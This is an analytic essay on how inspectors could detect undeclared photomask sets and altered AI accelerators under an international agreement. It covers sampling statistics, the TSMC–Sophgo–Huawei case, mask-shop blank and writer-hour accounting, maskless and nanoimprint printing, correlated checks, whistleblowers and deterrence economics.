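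In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), who develop such methods, write that the methods are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They propose using the regular, layered structure of chips to collect less data, which would also reduce radiation damage. Wiring may be easier to check because its upper levels are coarse. Zusman, Unglaub and Levi (2020) showed that nondestructive X-ray imaging can reveal which metal wires connect to each other.

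Ptychography of this quality needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Laboratory X-ray machines are more practical but have lower resolution. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the resolution of several experimental laboratory tools at 300 to 600 nm. The tightest wiring on a 7 nm-class chip repeats about every 40 nm, which is too fine for these tools to resolve. The paper presents a faster detector for such work, and notes that the sharpest chip inspection still uses electron microscopes, which destroy the region they examine.

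The public record consists of blind tests on areas of one or two square millimetres of chips made at 28 nm and above, and very sharp images of tiny areas of a 7 nm-class chip. There seems to be no published comparison of a whole 7 nm-class accelerator with its layout.

### How many chips to sample

Inspectors can't take every chip apart, so they would choose some at random. If a fraction p of the chips are non-compliant and inspectors examine n of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

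P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of chips are altered (p = 0.01) and inspectors sample 300, the chance of missing every altered chip is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one is about 95 per cent. A 95 per cent chance needs a sample of about 3/p, so if only one chip in a thousand were altered, inspectors would need about 3,000.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they test. If their laboratory catches only half of the altered chips it tests, the effective value of p falls to 0.5 per cent. The chance of an alarm from 300 chips then drops to about 78 per cent, and inspectors need to test 600 to get back to 95 per cent.

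It also assumes that the chips are independent, which they are not. A wafer passes under one set of masks, so all sixty accelerators on it normally carry the same circuit. If inspectors took their 300 chips from just five wafers, and one wafer in a hundred was altered, they would have only about a 5 per cent chance of finding an altered chip. They should take one chip from each of 300 wafers, so each chip needs a record of the wafer it came from. The host would keep those records, but inspectors could mark the wafers themselves as they left the line.

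Few laboratories could fully delayer 300 accelerators, but inspectors could instead examine a hundred randomly chosen security blocks on each chip. The blocks on one chip would cover about 0.04 square millimetres in total. Imaging them would take seven minutes per layer at the speed in the patent, or an hour and a half at the speed of the 2023 test. Even at the slower speed, imaging one layer of all 300 chips would take about nineteen days, plus preparation. If a host had disabled every block the same way, inspectors would probably catch it on the first altered chip, unless the microscope could not show the change. They would miss a bypass outside the blocks unless they fully delayered a few of the chips.

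The same rule of thumb applies to wafers on the production line. If a host had used altered masks on 1,000 wafers out of 10,000, inspectors would need to sample only about thirty.

Sampling fails if the illicit chips never enter the stock from which inspectors choose, because p is then zero however many illicit chips the host has elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore sample at several points, including the fab, the packaging plant and the data centres where the chips run, since a chip that skipped the declared warehouse might still turn up in a server.

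### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

In the best-documented case of a fab making AI chips for a forbidden user, the evidence came from a finished product. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when American rules barred it from making chips for the company without a licence. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B, one of China's leading AI accelerators. It found that TSMC had made the main die, the piece of silicon that does the computing.

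TechInsights told TSMC, which informed the US Department of Commerce in October 2024. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo, which denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly. Most accounts begin with the teardown, but one early press account said that TSMC had raised the alarm after a customer ordered a chip resembling Huawei's, so TSMC may have noticed the resemblance itself.

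Outside estimates range from two million to nearly three million dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, gave the higher figure. At sixty to eighty dies per wafer, these estimates imply between 25,000 and 50,000 wafers.

TSMC held the layout, made the masks, and knew how many wafers it had printed with them, which is almost everything a mask inspector would want. Any check of the masks or dies against the layout would have passed, because TSMC printed exactly what its customer had ordered. The false information was about who would use the chips, which the masks don't show. Sophgo also sold its own AI processors, so an order for an AI processor was not strange in itself, although an order for millions might have prompted more questions.

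A register of designs would have helped only if someone had compared its entries with products on the market. TechInsights could make that comparison because Huawei sold the Ascend commercially and a laboratory could obtain one. An outside laboratory could not do the same for chips that went straight into a closed military data centre.

The American response concentrated on the foundry's knowledge of its customers. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips of the 7 nm class or finer to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it issued a broader rule for all foundries and put Sophgo on the Entity List. Under the rule, a foundry must presume that a logic chip made in a 16 nm-class process or finer is a restricted AI accelerator, unless one of several exceptions applies:

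- The designer is one that the US government has approved or that meets the rule's conditions for authorisation.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and certain other places, and confirms that the package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same count.

The later thresholds are somewhat higher for packages without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI accelerators use. The foundry can estimate the number of transistors by multiplying the area of the die by the transistor density of its process. The rule counts the transistors in the whole package because a customer could otherwise order several small dies and join them into one accelerator. Foundries must also vet some designers and report sales to those designers. The rule does not require foundries to check the masks, and for TSMC such a check would have added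 little.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of a billion dollars or more, since the law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions. In May the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could breach American export rules, because Huawei had probably obtained the chips through a violation. In October 2025, a year after TSMC stopped the shipments, TechInsights found TSMC dies in samples of the newer 910C. Huawei had evidently built up a stock, so a verifier who began counting at the fab when an agreement took effect would miss chips the host had already stored.

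## Could an undeclared second mask set be detected?

Inspectors would probably find a full undeclared set made in a declared mask shop, as long as they could ask to see every numbered blank and the blank suppliers reported their shipments. It would be harder to detect a host that replaced only a few layers. Finding a secret mask shop would depend mostly on tracking its machines and on intelligence agencies. Printing without masks is still too slow, or too inaccurate, to make accelerators in volume.

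### Five routes to an unapproved chip

The table lists five ways a host could print an advanced chip from unapproved patterns. The last column is a judgement that assumes inspectors have the access described in earlier sections.

| Route | What it needs | Traces it leaves | Check most likely to find it | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set from the declared shop | About 80 blanks and 300 hours on electron-beam writers | Blank shipments, writer use, missing plates | A request for every numbered blank | Good |
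| A few replacement layers from that shop | About three blanks and 30 writer hours | The same, but much smaller | The same request, plus plate checks at the scanner | Fair |
| Order placed abroad | A foreign shop with the right machines | Order, mask data, payment, customs papers | Comparison of the order with the register | Good in countries that report |
| Covert shop | A mask writer, inspection machines, blanks, trained staff | Sales and service records of the machines | Machine tracking, intelligence | Poor to fair |
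| Printing without masks | Electron-beam machines for wafers, or nanoimprint machines | Machine sales, odd exposure counts | Exposure counts, chip teardowns | Good at volume |

Masks from the first four routes must all eventually enter a scanner, so a plate reader at each scanner could catch them. The readers would also support the exposure logs. However, they would not cover undeclared fabs, and the host's engineers, who would work beside them every day, could try to tamper with them.

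### Eighty blanks among twenty thousand

A mask shop can account for its blanks with a simple balance:

blanks received = masks shipped + scrap + stock

Here stock means the change in the number of unused blanks over the year. Suppose a shop starts 20,000 blanks, scraps 5 per cent of them, and ends the year with as many unused blanks as it had at the beginning. Its books read

20,000 = 19,000 + 1,000

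If the shop also writes an undeclared set of eighty masks and records those plates as scrap, the books read

20,080 = 19,000 + 1,080

Both versions of the accounts balance. The extra set uses 0.4 per cent of the blanks started, which equals 8 per cent of the usual scrap, so counting it as scrap raises the scrap rate from 5 to 5.4 per cent.

An inspector with only the totals could not conclude much from eighty extra rejects. If each plate had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the yearly scrap would have a standard deviation of about 31 plates, so eighty more would look slightly odd. Real scrap totals vary more, because a shop takes on harder masks or has a bad month with one machine. A fall in yield from 95 to 94 per cent, the industry average, would add 200 rejects.

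Nuclear inspectors face this problem at plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, where small measurement errors can add up to a worrying amount. Fuel assemblies are easier because inspectors can count them one by one, and masks can be counted the same way. If every blank has a serial number, the shop must be able to show inspectors each plate or tell them which fab has it. Eighty missing plates that might go unnoticed in a total would leave eighty serial numbers unaccounted for.

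Suppose inspectors ask to see fifty plates chosen at random from the 1,080 that the shop has recorded as scrap. If eighty of the 1,080 are missing, the request has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one missing plate. Checking all 1,080 would take 36 hours at two minutes each, which is reasonable for a year's output. The shop would have to keep its rejects, including the pieces of any broken plate, until the inspectors had seen them.

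Inspectors would not have to prove what was on a missing plate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a verifier can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. An agreement could similarly make losing a numbered blank a violation, with a small allowance for documented accidents.

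The method requires someone other than the host to count the blanks that arrive. A foreign supplier could number the blanks and send the verifier a list. If the host bought blanks from a domestic company, inspectors would need to count them at that company's factory, because a blank left off the list would not show up as missing. Inspectors would also want to record each blank's small irregularities, because a number alone could be copied.

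### The same test for writer hours

Time on the mask writers gives a second balance:

available hours = writing + maintenance + tests + idle time

If 30 per cent of the shop's 20,000 plates need an electron-beam writer, roughly the industry's share in 2019, and each takes ten hours, the shop needs 60,000 writing hours a year. Ten machines provide 87,600 hours, which leaves 27,600 for everything else.

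If thirty masks in the undeclared set need these machines, writing them takes 300 hours. That is 0.5 per cent of the writing time and about 1 per cent of the remaining hours, so the set would be even harder to notice in yearly totals of hours than in totals of scrap. A set with twenty EUV masks would need more time, since Peters and Stolberg report 14 to 18 hours for each, but its share would still be small.

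A daily record of when each machine is in use is more useful. A ten-hour write takes up 6 per cent of one machine's week, and the plate has to stay inside the machine throughout. Inspectors could put a camera at the door where plates enter and a meter on the power supply, then ask the shop to identify the plate for every long interval. What counts as long depends on the machine. Tekscend Photomask (2024), announcing a multi-beam writer for the Advanced Mask Technology Center in Dresden, said the machine cuts the writing time for complex designs from several days to between 7 and 12 hours. On such a machine, inspectors could concentrate on intervals of seven hours or more.

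Faster mask writers would weaken this test. If the newest IMS machine is as fast as the company claims, a plate that once took thirty hours to write would take less than three. Inspectors would have to examine many more intervals, and a short maintenance job would look much like writing a mask.

Neither balance shows that a plate carries the right pattern, because a shop could record the writing time honestly and enter the plate under a legitimate order. Requesting numbered plates would still help, because the customer's mask and the unapproved one cannot be on the same blank. Inspectors would then compare a sample of the plates with their registered data.

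### Three plates from the same shop

Someone could alter a chip by replacing the masks for a few layers and using the approved masks for the rest. Three replacement masks would be 0.015 per cent of the plates the shop starts each year and 0.3 per cent of those it scraps. Writing them would take thirty hours, about 0.1 per cent of the time the mask writers have left over for maintenance, tests and idling. These amounts are too small for any analysis of the shop's totals to detect.

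Random requests are also much less effective here. If three of the 1,003 plates recorded as scrap are missing, a request for fifty would expose at least one missing plate only 14 per cent of the time, so inspectors would have to see all 1,003. The 33 hours this takes are well worth spending, because the check covers the violation that is hardest to find in other ways. A complete count of rejects should therefore be an early demand in any negotiation.

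Inspectors could also detect an undeclared mask at the fab. To print an altered layer, the fab has to load the altered mask into a scanner in place of an approved one, and inspectors hold photographs of the approved mask. Honest fabs also receive new masks, so the arrival of one would not prove cheating, and inspectors would compare each new mask with the register before the fab used it. If the host evaded that check too, the altered circuit would still be on the chips, and a laboratory could find it if it knew which blocks to examine.

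### Orders placed abroad

A host could order some or all of the masks from a shop in another country. Few outside shops have shown that they can make critical layers for a 7 nm-class chip, and chipmakers keep most of that work in-house. The shop would also need data prepared for the host's process. That data would normally include optical corrections and alignment marks for the host's scanners, and these might identify the fab.

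This route leaves more evidence with outsiders than the other four. The foreign shop has the order and the mask data, a bank has the payment, and customs officers have the shipping papers. The size of an order can also show that a chip is advanced. Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative survey shows rising optimism in EUV lithography, multi-beam technology* reported in 2015 that mask sets for chips below the 22 nm class had passed sixty masks for the first time. The number varies by process, so it does not identify the chip as an accelerator.

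The Sophgo case shows that a customer can misrepresent who will use a chip. A mask shop that reports to a verifier has a simpler task than finding the true user, because it only sends the hash of the mask data for the verifier to look up on the register. A front company that ordered masks for an unregistered accelerator would fail this check whatever it said about its business.

The register would list only accelerators, however, and mask shops also make masks for advanced phone and server chips, so an agreement would need a rule for deciding which orders to check. It could borrow the presumption in the American rule for foundries and treat any advanced design whose chip nearly fills the exposure field as an accelerator until the customer showed otherwise. This would miss accelerators built from several small chips unless the rule also covered them.

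Shops in countries outside the agreement would have no duty to report. This gap is smaller for the critical layers, because nearly all the known shops with suitable machines are in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Europe and China. Many more shops could make the coarser layers.

### A shop that nobody declared

A covert mask shop could be small. One electron-beam writer running 7,000 hours a year could write the thirty critical masks for each of 23 sets. The shop would also need a laser writer for the coarser layers, equipment for etching, cleaning, inspection and repair, and a few dozen skilled people. All of this could fit in an ordinary-looking factory building, so satellite images would be little help in finding it.

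The mask writer is the hardest part to get. An older Semiconductor Engineering article, *Next-Gen Mask Writer Race Begins*, describes shaped-beam machines as the main tool for conventional optical masks at 10 nm and above, and as generally able to do leading-edge work. A covert shop making DUV masks for a 7 nm-class chip might therefore manage with an older writer. Technikum Wien's (2026) summary of a talk on the newest IMS machine names Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC as the manufacturers that most depend on the machine's speed. The list includes no Chinese company, which fits the export controls but does not prove that China has no such machine.

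Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for data centres, because the chain is narrow and secret data centres may be hard to detect. Similar reasoning applies to masks, because only a few companies make advanced mask writers. An agreement could require every state to declare each electron-beam writer by serial number, including old and resold machines, and the manufacturers could report where they had last serviced each one. If a host could not produce a writer that appeared in the manufacturer's records, that would be strong evidence of concealment. Those records would not include a machine that China had built for itself.

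Masks from a covert shop still have to reach a fab. If they go to a declared fab, the plate reader there should detect that they match no photograph. If the fab is secret too, the host needs scanners that cost tens of millions of dollars each and come mostly from ASML, along with hundreds of other machines, a steady supply of chemicals and a large workforce. A secret fab and mask shop together would be much easier to find than the mask shop alone.

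### Writing wafers with electrons

An electron beam can draw a circuit directly on a wafer, without a mask. Laboratories have done this for decades, and a company called eASIC has used it in production to customise a single layer of vertical connections. Speed limits the method. The shortest possible time for one layer on one wafer is

t = D × A × f / I

where D is the electric charge that the resist needs per unit area, A is the area of the wafer, f is the fraction of that area the beam has to expose, and I is the total current. A wafer 300 mm across has an area of 707 square centimetres. If the resist needs 50 microcoulombs per square centimetre and the beam exposes half the wafer, a current of one microampere, the maximum for the first generation of multi-beam mask writers, gives about five hours.

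That figure accounts only for charge. A wafer has about five times the area of a mask's pattern, so a machine that needs ten hours for a mask would need about fifty hours for a wafer, before allowing for the finer shapes.

Suppose a host wants 1,000 wafers and uses electron beams for thirty critical layers, which requires 30,000 passes. A scanner running at 200 wafers an hour would finish them in 150 hours. One electron-beam machine would take 17 years at five hours a pass and about 170 years at fifty hours. Even the fifty multi-beam mask writers that IMS had installed worldwide by 2023, working together, would need more than three years at the slower speed.

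Engineers have tried to build faster electron-beam machines for wafers, generally aiming for at least ten wafers an hour, but no machine has reached that rate in high-volume production. Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company that designed a machine with thousands of beams, went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought what remained. At ten wafers an hour, the 30,000 passes would take 3,000 machine-hours, or about six weeks on three machines. If such a machine appeared, mask controls would no longer be enough on their own, so an agreement should require states to declare electron-beam machines for wafers and should include a review of the technology every few years.

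A single layer is a more realistic use. At five hours each, 200 wafers would take 1,000 hours, about six weeks on one machine, and could yield up to 12,000 accelerators. The other layers would come from approved masks, so the host's exposure log would show 12,000 fewer exposures for the altered layer's approved mask than for the masks of the layers above and below it. The host would have to falsify the log to hide this, and a teardown would still show the altered layer.

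### Pressing the pattern into the resist

In nanoimprint lithography, a machine presses a patterned plate, called a template, into soft resist like a stamp. The template serves the same purpose as a mask, so an agreement should define masks to include templates. Canon released the first commercial machine of this kind for chipmaking in 2023. Canon (2024) announced that it had shipped one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in September of that year.

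Canon says its nanoimprint machine can make chips of the 5 nm class and beyond. Van Gerven (2025), in *Nanoimprint lithography won't compete with EUV anytime soon*, summarises an analysis in which the research firm SemiAnalysis rejects this claim. The firm found that a template lasts about fifty wafers in real use, less than a tenth of some claimed lifetimes. Errors in aligning one layer with the next are about four times too large for leading-edge chips. One machine prints about 25 wafers an hour, and a cluster about 100.

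Templates wear out quickly, which would make a secret run easier to detect. If each template lasted 50 wafers, printing 1,000 wafers with thirty layers would take 600 templates, while ordinary lithography would need thirty masks. Even if a template lasted 500 wafers, the host would need sixty. Manufacturers usually write one master template with an electron beam and press working copies from it, so the writer's log might list only the thirty masters, but a count of quartz plates would include all the copies.

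The Japanese mask maker DNP has a nanoimprint template with 10 nm lines. According to Bits&Chips' *DNP unveils 10 nm nanoimprint template for next gen chip production*, semiconductor customers are evaluating it and DNP plans mass production in 2027. Its sales target for the 2030 financial year is 4 billion yen (about 22 million euros). That is the cost of two or three conventional mask sets for advanced chips, so even DNP seems to expect a small market.

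China is also pursuing the technology, mainly for other products. In June 2026 the Chinese company Prinano delivered a nanoimprint machine to a maker of photonic chips, which handle light instead of electrical signals. Prinano says the machine cuts the manufacturing cost per wafer to a tenth of that with DUV lithography. VnEconomy's *Startup Trung Quốc sản xuất chip quang tử* reports that Prinano does not aim to replace production lines for AI accelerators, that it has published no yield or defect figures, and that no outside body has confirmed the results.

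虎嗅网's *深圳光芯片公司接收国产纳米压印设备 单片成本仅为DUV十分之一* (2026) reports that nanoimprint currently suits products with few layers, mostly under ten, and that its use for advanced logic chips is still exploratory. Memory is easier to make this way, and the article cites a consultancy report that Samsung used nanoimprint in producing flash memory as early as 2020. An accelerator is much harder because it has dozens of precisely aligned layers, so inspectors could require nanoimprint machines to be declared and monitor them without yet inspecting every one.

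### Masks made before the agreement

Blank counts and writer logs begin when inspectors arrive, so they would not include a mask set that the host made a year earlier. That set might print an accelerator with no governance features. SMIC has been making 7 nm-class chips for several years, so China already has mask sets of this kind.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using declarations and physical inspections to locate existing AI chips at a starting date, then monitoring them from then on. Masks could be inventoried in a similar way. The host would list every advanced mask set it owned, and inspectors would photograph every plate in the declared fabs and mask shops. At five minutes a plate, photographing a stocker of 3,000 masks would take 250 hours, or about ten days of continuous work. Inspectors could tell many of the plates apart at a glance, because a plate for an accelerator that fills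 the exposure field looks quite different from one with dozens of small chips side by side.

The inventory would not reveal a set that the host had moved elsewhere before the starting date, but inspectors could work backwards from finished chips. Every accelerator that a laboratory buys and opens must have come from some mask set, and the host should be able to show that set, name the foreign foundry that holds it, or document its destruction. Blank suppliers' old shipping records could give rough totals of the blanks shipped before the agreement, though the suppliers may not have kept each plate's identifying number.

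The IAEA did something comparable in South Africa. After the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, inspectors spent about two years checking its declared stock of nuclear material against its plants' operating records. The government gave them unusually free access and let them examine the weapons programme it had ended. A host that wanted to keep a secret mask set would be far less helpful. An amnesty for the first few months could improve the odds of finding old sets by letting their holders declare them without penalty.

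A hidden old mask set becomes less useful over time because the fab changes its scanners, resists and optical corrections, and masks made for the earlier process may then give poor yields. This could take several years if the fab deliberately kept an old production line running. Until then, the main protections are the plate reader at the scanner and the inspection of finished chips, which work regardless of the mask's age.

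### Adding up imperfect checks

If several checks are independent, the chance that at least one detects a violation is

P = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the detection chance of each check and Π means multiplying the terms together. Three checks with chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give

P = 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.79

None of the three checks is impressive alone, but together they would catch nearly four in five violations. These numbers are only examples, since there seem to be no published tests of how often any of these checks works on masks.

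The formula fails if the checks share a weakness. Suppose all three rely on the host's records, and the host manages to forge those records completely in four cases out of ten. All three checks then fail together. For their overall chances to remain 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, they must succeed in 50, 67 and 83 per cent of the cases with honest records. In those cases at least one succeeds 97 per cent of the time, and the overall chance is

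P = 0.6 × 0.97 = 0.58

Adding more checks of the same records to the first three could never raise the total chance of detection above 0.60. A single additional check that did not depend on the host's records, with a 0.40 chance of detection, would raise the total from 0.58 to 0.75.

The same organisation writes the count of scrapped plates, the writer log and the exposure log, so they are not three independent checks. The supplier's list of blanks, the verifier's own camera and a chip taken from a data centre provide evidence from different sources, but even these can share a fault. Mask inspection and chip teardown both use the registered layout as their reference, so if the reviewers overlooked a bypass in that layout, neither would detect it.

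### Collusion along the supply chain

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examines cooperation between dishonest people at different stages of a chip's life. It divides that life into eight stages, from concept to end of life, and rates the severity of each combination of colluders from 0 to 10.

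The first example is a hidden malicious circuit, which someone can insert during design, integration (the joining of blocks from different suppliers) or manufacturing. The severity is 10 if people at all three stages collude, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. Designers matter more because they know the design well enough to make the hidden circuit respond only to a very rare input, while a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to detect. More colluders can also insert more hidden circuits, which raises the chance that one escapes notice.

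On this scale, a score of 10 is worse than a score of 6, but the paper does not say how much worse, and neither number is a probability of detection. The ranking of designers above manufacturers may not hold for masks, because a host that wants to disable a licence check does not need a rare trigger, and the verifier's approval of the design limits what a dishonest designer can do without help from the mask shop or fab.

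The paper is still useful for judging whether checks are independent. It treats testing as a critical stage because compromised testers let bad chips through. A government could direct the designer, mask shop, fab and test laboratory at once. Their records would then agree whether or not they were true, and a verifier who counted each agreement as new evidence would become more confident without good reason. To find these cases, a verifier can ask who would have to lie for each check to fail. If the answer for two checks is the same ministry, they should count as one.

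A chip's built-in governance features depend on its masks, so they cannot independently check those masks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification, only one of which consists of features built into the chip. Devices that intercept data between chips and sensors that measure a data centre's power use do not rely on the accelerator's circuitry. An accelerator from an undeclared mask set could evade its built-in licence check but still be visible to these devices and sensors if it ran in a monitored data centre.

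### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

The more people a violation needs, the more likely it is that somebody will report it. If n people know about it and each has a chance w of speaking up, the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − w)ⁿ

If w is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one person talks is about 40 per cent with fifty people and about 10 per cent with ten. A full undeclared set might involve fifty people, while three replacement layers might need only ten. A host hiding masks would choose people it trusted, so w could be far below 1 per cent. Collusion makes the records less reliable but also increases the number of people who could talk.

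Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart write that they are likely to be effective for many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The more cautious view seems right for a small mask operation in a state that punishes leaks severely. Both works agree that these programmes have precedents. The programmes also need no new technology, so they could start while engineers were still building plate readers.

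A reporting channel for mask workers could focus on specific acts. Technicians might not know that a plate belonged to an undeclared set, but they would notice an instruction to write a plate without a number or to move a reject out of the scrap store. The parties to an agreement could tell them in advance that these acts are violations, and offer them asylum, money, and protection for their families.

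Intelligence agencies can look for evidence that inspectors have no right to see, such as an order for a mask writer placed through an intermediary, or a group of mask engineers who have all moved to the same employer. *Verification for International AI Governance* says methods that do not need the other state's cooperation can reveal its activities in broad outline but are of limited use for learning details about computation. Similarly, intelligence agencies might find a covert mask shop but would seldom notice three undeclared plates made in a declared one.

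Evidence from spies is also hard to share, because the intelligence agency may be unwilling to reveal its source and other states may suspect that it invented the evidence. Such evidence is most useful for telling inspectors where to look, as in the nuclear cases where tips led them to secret sites. The agreement should therefore allow inspectors to visit an undeclared building on suspicion and to ask for particular plates without explaining why.

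### What a second set costs and what it is worth

The price of a second mask set will not deter a state. A 7 nm-class set costs about 10 million dollars, and making 1,000 wafers with it might add another 10 million. If each wafer has sixty chips and half of them work, the host gets 30,000 accelerators, which would be worth 600 million dollars at 20,000 dollars each. The masks and wafers together would cost about 3 per cent of that.

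A host that cared only about money would compare its expected gain and loss. If detection leads to confiscation of the chips, cheating pays when

(1 − P) × V > P × L + C

where V is the value of the chips, C the cost of making them and L the penalty on top of losing them. With V at 600 million dollars and C at 20 million, a detection chance of 0.79 means that a penalty of about 134 million dollars is enough to remove the gain. With a chance of 0.58, the figure for checks that share the host's records, it takes 400 million.

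A government may value the accelerators far above their market price, especially if it cannot buy others. If it valued them at ten times that price, the necessary penalties would be about 1.6 billion dollars in the first case and 4.3 billion in the second. Sanctions could reach that size, but a state that expected a lasting military advantage might accept them.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors find the violation in time to seize the chips. If they find it after the host has finished using them, it would take a penalty of about 730 million dollars to cancel a gain of 580 million, even with a detection chance of 0.79. A wafer takes about three months to pass through a fab, so a yearly count of rejected plates could come nine months too late. Inspectors should therefore check rejects at least every month and compare the plates at the scanners every day.
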